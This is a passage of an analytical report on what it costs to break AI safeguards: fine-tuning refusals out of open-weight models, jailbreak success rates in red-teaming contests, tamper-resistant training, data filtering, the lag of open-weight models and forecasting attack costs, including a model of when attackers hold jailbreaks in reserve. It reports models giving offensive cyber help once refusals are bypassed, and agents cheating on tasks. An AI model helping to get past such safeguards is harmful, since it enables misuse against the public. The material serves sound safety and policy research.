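For a model of 70 billion parameters, Lermen and colleagues reported a cost of at most $200, and Volkov later reported at most $2.50. The work was cheap in both years, but the eightyfold difference between these upper limits doesn't show how fast the price fell. The two figures also cover different expenses. Lermen and colleagues paid for new training examples, while Volkov reused examples from earlier projects and counted only the rent of the GPU.

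Volkov also describes a longer decline, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov estimated the 2022 figure by taking the 24 GPU-hours another team had needed to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and scaling them up to a 65-billion-parameter model. Both models date from 2023. The comparison also holds exam scores constant instead of the model, so the target shrinks from 65 billion parameters to 8 billion. It therefore measures quantity C, the price of a fixed capability, and much of the decline comes from developers fitting the same ability into smaller models.

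Someone who copies the result pays even less. The changes to the parameters fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model. Volkov reports that a good version of the 70-billion-parameter model with refusals removed was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original, after which an attacker's only cost was the download.

Testers of some recent open-weight models had almost no safeguards to overcome. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that testers got past refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model released that month, helped with offensive cyber work without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

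### Whether a broken model keeps its abilities

Researchers call the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken the "jailbreak tax". Gleave gives two examples, a loss of up to 92% in the ETH Zurich study of 2025 and almost none in Anthropic's work of 2026. These are compatible because 92% is the worst case and Anthropic tested newer, more capable models. The universal jailbreaks found by the UK AI Security Institute also reduced accuracy only slightly, but the institute's standard requires this, so they show that a small loss is possible, not that it is typical.

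Removing refusals by fine-tuning usually reduces a model's accuracy on standard exams only slightly. Lermen and colleagues' Llama 2 model rose from 62% to 63% on a broad test of knowledge. Volkov's fine-tuning lowered the larger Llama 3 model's score on school mathematics from 92% to 87%, and the smaller model's from 76% to 68%. Their other scores changed by less than five points.

Multiple-choice exams can miss the damage that removing safeguards does to a model's capabilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a set of programs from FAR.AI for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards, also has models answer trivia questions in their own words. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of these answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the refusal behaviour out of the parameters, which requires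 no training, left the quality almost unchanged. So if an attack greatly reduces the quality of a model's answers, the attacker has probably chosen the wrong method.

Even a small loss of accuracy matters in a long project. If a procedure has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 95%, the whole procedure is right 36% of the time. At 90% per step, this falls to 12%. An attacker who can test each step before taking the next loses much less, and testing is easier with code than with laboratory work.

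Dombrowski and colleagues combine a model's compliance and knowledge into one score. They multiply the share of dangerous requests the model answers by its accuracy on related but harmless exam questions. A model with 85% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests scores 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, it scores 0.81. They call the difference between the two scores the "safety gap".

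In the two families they tested, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the gap widened as the models got larger. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for a Llama model with one billion parameters to about 85% for one with 405 billion, but most of the original models scored below 0.05 because they refused. A developer who tests only the intact model will therefore miss most of the growth in what an attacker can get from it. The product is a rough measure, because the accuracy comes from harmless questions and guessing would get a quarter of them right.

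The size of the largest Llama model did create one practical obstacle. The toolkit could only handle models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end GPUs, so the team had to write separate code to fine-tune this one. An attacker would need someone who could write such code, or a copy of it.

### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can undo the training. Some researchers have responded by training models to resist fine-tuning, usually by simulating the attacker's fine-tuning during training. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo this resistance within several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once after a small batch of examples.

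Newer methods may last longer. *PATCHER* is a defence that trains models against stronger simulated attacks, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that running more fine-tuning steps on the same data becomes less effective at breaking it. But an attacker doesn't have to fine-tune at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that models given two kinds of tamper-resistant training still gave harmful answers under attacks that involve no training. Attackers did not need to try more settings on models with eight billion parameters than on models with one billion. Further training against one of these attacks restored the refusals, though a different attack might still succeed.

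O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of the model by filtering its training data. They listed 6,178 technical terms common in papers on the subject and dropped any document that contained at least two. In a less strict version, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents, and those it classed as harmless were kept. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents, and even the most elaborate version took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

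The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other defences, but the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after it.

However, the models were small, and even the unfiltered one had limited knowledge of biology. It scored 43% on questions chosen to be hard to guess, compared with about 34% for the filtered models and 25% for random guessing. The experiment therefore measures how long a modest difference lasts. It cannot show how a much more capable model would behave, since that model might infer some of the missing material from training data on related subjects.

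Filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters less than it first appears, because such an attacker has already found the right text and could read it himself, so the model can only help him understand it.

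Filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic language did not reliably stop fine-tuning from restoring it, since a model can produce toxic language without specialist knowledge. Cyberattacks probably fall between these two cases, because much of the skill of writing an exploit is ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove.

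### Checking the $200 estimate

An estimate of about $200 is in circulation for the computing cost of the 10,000-step attack. The number of operations gives a way to check it. On top of the two operations per parameter that a model performs to read a token, training needs about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Fine-tuning a model with P parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6PD operations:

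6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (305 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19

A modern data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion useful operations per second needs about nine hours for this. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models at about the same speed. They processed 550 billion tokens in 15,632 GPU-hours, so 305 million tokens would take 8.7 hours. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, the attack costs about $17, less than a tenth of the estimate.

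Part of the gap may come from an ambiguous sentence. O'Brien and colleagues ran four slight variations of the attack and report that "these attacks" took about 17 hours on two GPUs. If each run took that long, it used 34 GPU-hours and cost $68 at $2 per GPU-hour, or $204 at $6. If all four runs together took that long, each used 8.5 GPU-hours on average. The second reading is probably right, because it agrees almost exactly with the calculation.

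An attacker would still probably spend more than $17, because the first run seldom uses the best settings. About a dozen attempts would cost $200, so the estimate is reasonable for the whole effort but too high for a single run.

Neither figure is the price of breaking the safeguard, because the filtered models had still not been broken when the tests stopped. The $17 is therefore a lower-bound estimate, and it would have been higher if the team had continued for longer. The bound is low because a thousand steps cost only $1.70 at this price. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

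They expect the training data to be the larger expense, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time to assemble a suitable dataset. The biology papers, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. The cost of assembling the data is a discovery cost, so it protects the public only until someone shares a finished dataset. Nobody has measured how much the quality of the data affects the attack.

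### Whether resistance grows with the model

Fine-tuning a larger model costs more per token, so if undoing a safeguard takes the same number of tokens at every model size, the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters. If larger models also require more tokens, the cost rises faster than model size. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured this in November 2026 on four models with between 113 million and about one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

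They first removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. For some models, they also took one training step in the opposite direction on medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps, which made the model worse at predicting those documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
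|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

With filtering alone, larger models took slightly fewer tokens to restore, so the computing power needed rose a little more slowly than the number of parameters. With suppression, restoring a model nine times as large took about fifty times as much computing power. The damage was mainly in medicine, though the largest model also became somewhat worse at biology.

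Undoing the suppression could become expensive if this trend continued to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but that is a long extrapolation from four small models, and the largest was suppressed with a weaker setting than the rest. By the 6PD rule, restoring the largest model takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, or half a minute on one GPU, which costs only about two cents.

These token counts are far lower than the 305 million tokens that the models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model may achieve much of that by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. When Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on medical questions, the suppressed models were still behind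 the filtered ones at the end of the attack, long after they had caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting text. The counts are therefore useful for comparing defences within one study but not across studies.

Even a perfect defence of this kind can't raise the cost of an attack above the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, because no attacker would pay more than that to undo a safeguard. For the models of O'Brien and colleagues, that limit is about $31,000 (15,632 GPU-hours at $2 per hour).

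### The cheapest route

Quantity C, the price of the cheapest route to a capability, can be written as a minimum over the models that an attacker can reach:

C = minimum over models m of (A_m + D_m + n·U_m)

For each model m, A_m is the cost of access, D_m is the cost of finding a jailbreak or removing the refusals, U_m is the cost of each use, and n is the number of uses. A model counts only if it has the capability, so a filtered open-weight model is excluded unless D_m also covers the cost of teaching it what it lacks. If one developer releases an equally capable model without filtering, the attacker will use that one, and other developers' filtering will not change C.

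Suppose a capability first appears in a closed model that costs $14,200 to break, which is FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strongest models it tested. Some months later, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters gains the same capability. Volkov fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples. If each example has 500 tokens, fine-tuning the new model on that many takes 6 × 10^12 × 2.5 × 10^6 = 1.5 × 10^19 operations, or about ten GPU-hours and $20. We multiply this by ten to allow for failed runs and the many GPUs needed to hold such a large model, so D is $200.

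For the cost of each use, UK AISI provides realistic prices. One long simulated cyberattack, in which the model reads and writes 100 million tokens, cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus models and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Leaving out the cost of access gives these totals:

| Number of uses | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,285 | $246 | 58 |
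| 100 | $22,700 | $4,800 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | $99,200 | $46,200 | 2.1 |

The numbers come from different models, so only the pattern matters. Someone who needs the capability once saves almost the whole cost of the jailbreak when the open-weight model is released. Someone who needs it a thousand times spends most of the money on running the model, so safeguards make little difference to the total on either route.

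Sometimes a less protected closed model offers a cheap route to a capability before any open-weight model does, and C falls as soon as that closed model comes out. FAR.AI's random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, less than the $200 assumed here for the open-weight model. The company that runs a closed model can still patch it and ban or report the attacker. When an open-weight model lowers C, the change is harder to reverse, because people keep their copies even if the developer withdraws the model.

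Running a large model privately costs more than these prices suggest, because they are the developers' advertised rates, and a company that serves many customers at once uses its hardware more efficiently than one person can. Suppose an attacker rents eight GPUs for $16 an hour and processes 2,000 tokens per second, a speed invented for this example. A run of 100 million tokens then takes 14 hours and costs about $220 instead of $46. At that price, the closed model becomes cheaper after about a hundred runs, if the jailbreak keeps working and the account stays open. Few attackers would reach that many runs. Someone who only wants written answers needs only thousands of tokens, so the cost of running the model hardly matters to them.

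The prices of open-weight models also vary widely. UK AISI puts the cost of the same run at $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it did not get as far into the attack. On shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both always solve, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The time until C falls depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed ones. UK AISI measured this lag for hacking by finding the closed model that each new open-weight model equalled. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. These two results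 give the range of 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The lag has probably shortened, but the evidence is limited. The new range is based on two open-weight models and overlaps with the old one. The tests on simulated networks are few, so the institute gives them less weight than the short tasks. However, the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so these may be slightly more capable than they appeared.

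The lag also depends on the kind of task. For general ability, the UK AI Security Institute reported a lag of four months on a broad set of benchmarks at the end of 2025, and up to eight months on a measure based on how long a task takes a person. The institute suggests that developers of open-weight models may optimise for popular benchmarks, or that their models have more trouble with long tasks. The hacking results also show a longer lag on longer tasks, so attackers may have an open-weight model that can produce a single exploit months before they have one that can carry out an entire intrusion. The hacking figures don't apply to biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

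A lag measured this way is shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out. If open-weight models come out every three months and each is four months behind at release, the lag grows to nearly seven months before the next release brings it back to four. How long a particular capability stays available only in closed models depends partly on when in this cycle it appears.

Sudden advances can lengthen the lag. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with CAISI, the American government's testing centre, placed it significantly below the most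 recent closed models.

### The adaptation buffer

The lag is part of the "adaptation buffer", the time defenders have to prepare for a capability they know is coming before malicious people can use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner contrasts the falling cost of reproducing a given capability with the rising cost of training the best model. Governments can track the few companies able to build the most advanced model, but not everyone able to reproduce an old one.

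Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium to build. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner concludes that trying to withhold a fixed capability forever would become oppressive and ineffective, and that governments should use the delay to make society harder to harm.

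Suppose testers foresee a capability three months before the release of the first closed model that has it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after that release. The buffer lasts eight months. If a working jailbreak for the closed model starts circulating one month after release, the buffer shrinks to four months. Strong safeguards on the closed model can preserve the full eight.

Toner proposes lengthening the buffer at both ends. Better forecasts and trials of what models can help people do would start it earlier. Developers could end it later by waiting before they release open-weight models with new capabilities. In this example, a three-month delay would lengthen the buffer by three months, as long as no other developer released an equivalent model first.

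Four to seven months is not much time, but it may be enough for software companies to find and fix many flaws with the help of the best closed models, though some of their customers will install the fixes late. Toner's proposals for biology include stockpiles of protective equipment, wider monitoring for disease and a universal flu vaccine. A vaccine takes years to develop, so work on it would have to begin long before any model had the capability the vaccine was meant to guard against.

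## Whether attack costs can be forecast

To make good use of an adaptation buffer, defenders have to predict when it will end, which means forecasting quantity C, the lowest cost of obtaining a capability by any route. A developer planning its next safeguard cares more about quantity B, the cost of breaking the best safeguard in use. There seems to be no published forecast of either quantity in hours or dollars. A forecaster could use several series of measurements, but most are short, and extrapolating from the best-known figures gives a badly wrong answer.

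### Questions that a result can settle

"Will jailbreaks get cheaper?" is a poor forecasting question because people who made opposite predictions could both claim to have been right. A forecaster has to name the quantity, the attacker profile, the domain of the harmful requests, the date and the resolution rule, which is the procedure for deciding the outcome. The resolution rule needs the most care because it has to cover cases where testers stop before breaking a strong safeguard, which happens often, and cases where they publish nothing, which happens sometimes.

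For quantity A, a downloadable model is the best subject. A good question is: "By 31 December 2027, will anyone publish an attack that uses less than $1,000 of computing power and brings the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model of O'Brien and colleagues to within one percentage point of the unfiltered model on the same biology questions?" The attacker is an engineer who can fine-tune models on rented GPUs, can train only on published papers, and may not put the answers in the prompt. The question resolves as "yes" once a second team has repeated the result.

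For quantity B, one could ask: "How many hours will AISI's red team need to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the hosted system that takes longest, among those it tests in the second half of 2027?" The question is about specialists with the inside information that developers have given AISI in the past, because a question about outsiders might never get an answer. It resolves to the figure AISI publishes by 31 March 2028. If the team finds no universal jailbreak, the answer is "more than" the hours it spent. If AISI publishes no figure by that date, the question is void.

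A question about quantity C needs a fixed capability. A suitable one is the ability to break into Zero Energy, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated computer network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The question would be: "On 31 December 2027, what is the lowest cost of one successful attack on Zero Energy using any publicly available model?" It would assume that the attacker can run published software but cannot invent a jailbreak. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so whoever settles the question has to add the cost of getting past those safeguards.

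### The available data

| Series | Length | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours from the UK AI Security Institute | A handful of results since 2024 | Poor: the domain, the testers' access and the kind of attack all vary |
| Hours spent by bounty hunters | A few totals since 2024 | Poor: prizes, participants and criteria differ |
| Gray Swan's public contests | 19 since September 2024 | Mixed: one organiser, but changing tasks and testers |
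| Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks | 54 models, published together in December 2026 | Good between models, unknown over time |
| Prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | One edition, with four models | Good between models, except for the lower-bound estimates |
| The lag of open-weight models in hacking | Two periods, 2025 and 2026 | Fair: the same testers, but few models |
| Prices of GPU time and model queries | Many years | Good, but they cover only part of the cost |

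The series that come closest to measuring the cost of a jailbreak are short or inconsistent. Computing prices have the longest record, but they are little help in estimating the cost of the specialist's time. FAR.AI could turn its leaderboard into a useful series by running the same toolkit on new models every few months and continuing to run it on an old one. Without the old model for comparison, a change in the cost of a jailbreak could come from the toolkit rather than the new models.

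### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The largest public set of comparable results is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though many of the benchmarks concern other problems, such as AI agents that cheat on their tasks. Two of them measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, each on 54 models. The testers use both single messages and longer conversations to try to jailbreak a model, and they report the chance that one attempt succeeds. These are the scores of the three newest models with misuse results, all from November 2026:

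| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Average attempts per biological break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 34 |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of the models' training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal also reports that the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, so a score for one attempt understates what a persistent attacker can get.

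The attacks come from public contests, in which people compete for prizes by breaking models whose names they don't know. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 such contests on 147 models and paid out more than $1 million. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, attempts to break OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate among the 24 models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 11.4%. These rates work out to an average of about 333 attempts per break for Terra and about 9 for Nemotron.

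These numbers are for one harmful request, not for a universal jailbreak. The next request may need another 333 attempts and a different prompt. FAR.AI's lower bound for its two strongest models is also 333, but it counts candidate jailbreaks, each of which could take 103 attempts to test.

The time and money an attempt takes also vary. A person who spends two minutes writing each message needs about 11 hours for 333 messages, while a program could send them for a few dollars.

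The averages also hide large differences between people. For one group of 26 models, Gray Swan counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or one in every 36. The messages came from 4,508 red-teamers, who sent about 1,260 each on average. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the rest may have given up after a few messages, but skill must also have varied a great deal, because if every message had had the same chance of success, anyone who sent 1,260 would almost certainly have broken something. A forecast therefore has to specify whether the attacker is a typical participant or one of the best.

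If Gray Swan keeps the same test items, the tracker will show how well new models resist known attacks. That would help to forecast B, although it would miss new attacks. If the company updates the items to include new attacks, scores from before and after the change won't be comparable. The tracker's benchmark for another kind of attack had already reached version 2.0 by 2 December.

### Extending two points

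The UK AI Security Institute's best-known comparison shows how badly a simple trend can fail. Its testers broke one leading system in ten minutes and another, released six months later, in a little over seven hours. That is a 42-fold rise. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* rounds it to a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which makes it sound like a rate that might continue. If it did continue for another year, or two more periods of six months, the time needed would be

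7 × 42 × 42 ≈ 12,300 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about six years of full-time work for one specialist.

This forecast depends heavily on the shorter of the two measurements. If the earlier system took t hours to break, the growth factor is 7/t and the forecast is 7 × (7/t)² hours, so halving t quadruples the forecast.

| Time to break the earlier system | Growth in six months | Forecast one year later |
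|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84-fold | 49,000 hours |
| 10 minutes | 42-fold | 12,300 hours |
| 15 minutes | 28-fold | 5,500 hours |
| 3 hours | 2.3-fold | 38 hours |

In the last row, the tester of the earlier system only had to copy a public attack. If discovering that attack had taken three hours (a hypothetical figure), comparing the two discovery times would give a forecast of 38 hours instead of 12,300.

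The apparent cause of the 42-fold rise is another reason not to expect a repeat. The UK AI Security Institute says the improvement followed the addition of new layers of safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and repair universal jailbreaks. A company may gain a great deal from installing its first good filter, but it can make that gain only once.

Both systems came out in 2024 or 2025, so the forecast year had ended by late 2026. In that time, AISI often needed only hours to jailbreak OpenAI's new models for cyberattacks, but that doesn't refute a forecast about biology. AISI's automated attack of February 2026 on the best-defended filters, which took experts months to develop, is more relevant. If two specialists worked on it full time for three months, they spent about 1,000 hours, less than a tenth of the forecast. Bounty hunters, however, spent more than 1,000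 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with one taking 2,000 hours or 20,000. The later evidence makes the forecast of 12,300 hours look much too high, but it doesn't provide a good replacement estimate.

### The case for forecasting

People who think attack costs are predictable can point to three regularities.

Computing gets cheaper over time, but this lowers the cost of an attack only slightly if most of the money goes to a specialist. If the price of model queries halved every year, AISI's automated search, which cost at most $330, would cost at most about $83 in two years. But 1,000 hours of a specialist's time at $60 an hour costs $60,000, so the combined cost would fall by less than half of one percent. Computing prices are therefore a good guide only for attacks that need little skill, such as sending thousands of random variations. They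 could become a better guide if AI agents took over the specialist's work, as they have begun to do with the design of attack algorithms, because attackers would then pay for computing instead of a person's time.

Success also rises smoothly with the number of attempts. Researchers used the power law for repeated sampling to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. However, the law only predicts the effect of repeating the same kind of attack on the same model. Next year's attack on next year's model will have different constants, and nobody has a formula for how those change. The law also doesn't cover universal jailbreaks.

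Finally, open-weight models match the capabilities of the best closed ones after a delay that testers can measure, most recently four to seven months for hacking. The cost of developing a model with a given capability is falling, so there is reason to expect this pattern to continue even if one developer stops publishing its weights.

The lag was measured on only a few models and depends on the task, so it may not hold for a capability that appears suddenly. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before GPT-6 Astra, failed in every attempt. A lag measured on easier networks does not show when an open-weight model will be able to do the same. Still, this regularity describes change over time and bears directly on quantity C, so it supports a forecast better than the other two regularities do.

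### The case against

Defenders react to attacks and to forecasts of them. If a company believes a forecast that its safeguard will become cheap to break, it can add a layer, which would make the forecast wrong. Davies attributes the gains so far to effort and investment. Forecasting B therefore requires predicting the budgets and priorities of a few companies, which seldom publish them. The companies also replace their products quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a forecast of B for a year ahead is about a system that nobody has built yet.

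New attack methods tend to appear suddenly, so the cost of breaking a safeguard may stay level for months and then fall sharply when somebody publishes one. The earlier costs don't help predict the fall. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It argues that analysts of catastrophic risk often can't assign good probabilities because they haven't thought of the events in question.

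Many measurements are only bounds, and a series of lower-bound estimates can rise just because testers search for longer each time.

Other results give upper bounds on cost. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, that received one plain question at a time. The testers used no jailbreaks and never asked again after a refusal. They warn that all their figures are lower bounds on how much harmful help the models give, so the figures put an upper limit on what that help costs. FAR.AI's "more than $14,200" is a lower bound on cost, and combining the two without noting the difference would produce a meaningless trend.

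Testers and tasks can change even within one series, as they did in Gray Swan's contests (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some open-weight models within minutes and usually broke the best-guarded models within about a day. The most successful red-teamer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

By October 2026 Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Preparing such attacks takes more technical skill. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. He also says developers have made these models substantially more robust. If break rates fall from one contest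 to the next, the cause could be stronger safeguards, harder tasks or a change in who takes part.

### Attacks held in reserve

The data may also be misleading because attackers choose when to reveal what they can do. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out when it pays to wait. Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak that nobody else knows. Every h months, the chance that it still works halves, because the company may improve its filters or somebody else may find and report the jailbreak. Meanwhile models improve, and what the attacker could do with a jailbroken model grows by one unit every τ months, starting from one unit today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

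U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The value is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. For τ, the essay takes 4.3 months, an estimate of how long it took for the length of the tasks that AI models can complete to double. The formula then gives these results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best time to wait | Chance that it still works | Expected value (using it today = 1) |
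|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months or less | None | 100% | 1 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

An attacker should therefore wait if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. At a half-life of a year, waiting nearly doubles the expected value, even though the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by the end of the wait.

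The result depends on the essay's assumption that the value of misuse grows steadily, but it could level off in some domains or grow faster. An attacker gains nothing by waiting if they only want one set of instructions that today's models can already give. For an attacker who wants to break into a network like Zero Energy, a jailbreak would have been useless on GPT-5.6 Sol but very valuable two months later if it still worked on GPT-6 Astra.

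The model also leaves out several reasons to act early. A criminal may need money now. Two groups that hold the same jailbreak each have a reason to use it before the other exposes it. An attacker may be able to use a jailbreak a few times without anyone noticing and still keep it for later. And the argument fails for companies that don't repair weaknesses, because using a jailbreak against them doesn't make it stop working any sooner.

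The essay suggests that skilled groups may be waiting to look for jailbreaks until models become useful enough to them. If they then started, the data would look as it would if attackers had released a hidden stock of jailbreaks, with attacks suddenly getting better just as models became more dangerous.

This problem affects bounty results and records of actual misuse much more than AISI's results. AISI pays its specialists to find and report jailbreaks, so they have no reason to hold any back. A company that sees few serious attacks and few bounty claims may have a strong safeguard, or its model may not yet be capable enough for attackers to use a good jailbreak on it. A forecaster who relies on such data should allow for a sudden fall in B when a much more capable model comes out.

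### Ways to make a forecast

A trend line is the simplest method, but it needs many comparable measurements. Any two points lie exactly on a line, so AISI's two measurements give no way to estimate how wrong the forecast might be. The open-weight lag and computing prices are better suited to trend lines. Scaling laws predict only how much more successful an attack becomes with a larger budget. They would help someone who already knew which attack and model to consider.

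Survival models suit the data on expert hours better, because they can include tests in which nobody broke the system. Medical researchers use them when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose testers break three systems after 6, 7 and 30 hours and give up on two others after 50 hours each. The average of the three successes is about 14 hours, which is far too low because it ignores the two systems they failed to break. A simple survival model divides all 143 hours of testing by the three breaks and gets about 48 hours per break.

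With only three breaks, the 95% confidence interval for this average runs from about 16 to 230 hours. The calculation assumes that the systems are equally strong and that every hour of testing has the same chance of success. With more data, a forecaster could let that chance depend on the domain, the testers' access and the number of layers.

Survival models are more useful with better data, as research on software exploits shows. The same essay notes that Ablon and Bogart estimated that half of all zero-day exploits survive for about five years before someone discovers and discloses the flaw. If the risk of discovery were constant, about 13% of the surviving exploits would be lost each year. Someone with a large collection could use that rate to plan for losses without knowing which exploits would be lost next.

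The same approach could give an average lifetime for jailbreaks if developers recorded when each one first worked and when it stopped working. But the five-year figure doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because companies often replace a hosted model within months. Under the essay's formula, an attacker would wait almost seven years if the half-life were five, which is implausible for AI models.

When data are scarce, forecasters can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The study asked 272 experts about the harm that various AI risks might cause. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm at 21.5% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. If that interval describes the precision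 of the average, as such intervals usually do, readers can infer little from it about how much the experts disagreed and nothing about whether they were right.

The study's organisers also asked for separate estimates if institutions carry on as they are and if they make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. Forecasters of B could similarly ask what a jailbreak will cost if the leading developer adds a new layer and if it doesn't, which would separate the behaviour of attackers from the choices of companies. The organisers described their two scenarios only briefly because they feared that specific numbers would bias the answers. That was sensible for a survey about harm, but a forecast of costs needs precise conditions so that someone can check it later.

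Carpenter and colleagues recommend writing out detailed scenarios before attaching numbers to them. For attack costs, the scenarios could include events that a trend line would leave out, such as a new attack that gets past every current filter, a leak of a company's red-teaming tools, or the unexpected release of a very capable open-weight model. If, for illustration, each of these three had an independent 10% chance of happening within a year, the chance of at least one would be 27%.

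Prediction contests add an incentive to be accurate, because participants gain or lose points when a question resolves. No contest seems to have covered attack costs. Contests would work well for the open-weight lag, which no single participant can do much to change. A question about whether anyone will break a particular safeguard is riskier, because a participant could predict a break and then cause it. A public forecast that a model will soon be cheap to break might also attract attackers.

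The closest thing to a forecast is the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, October 2026). It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

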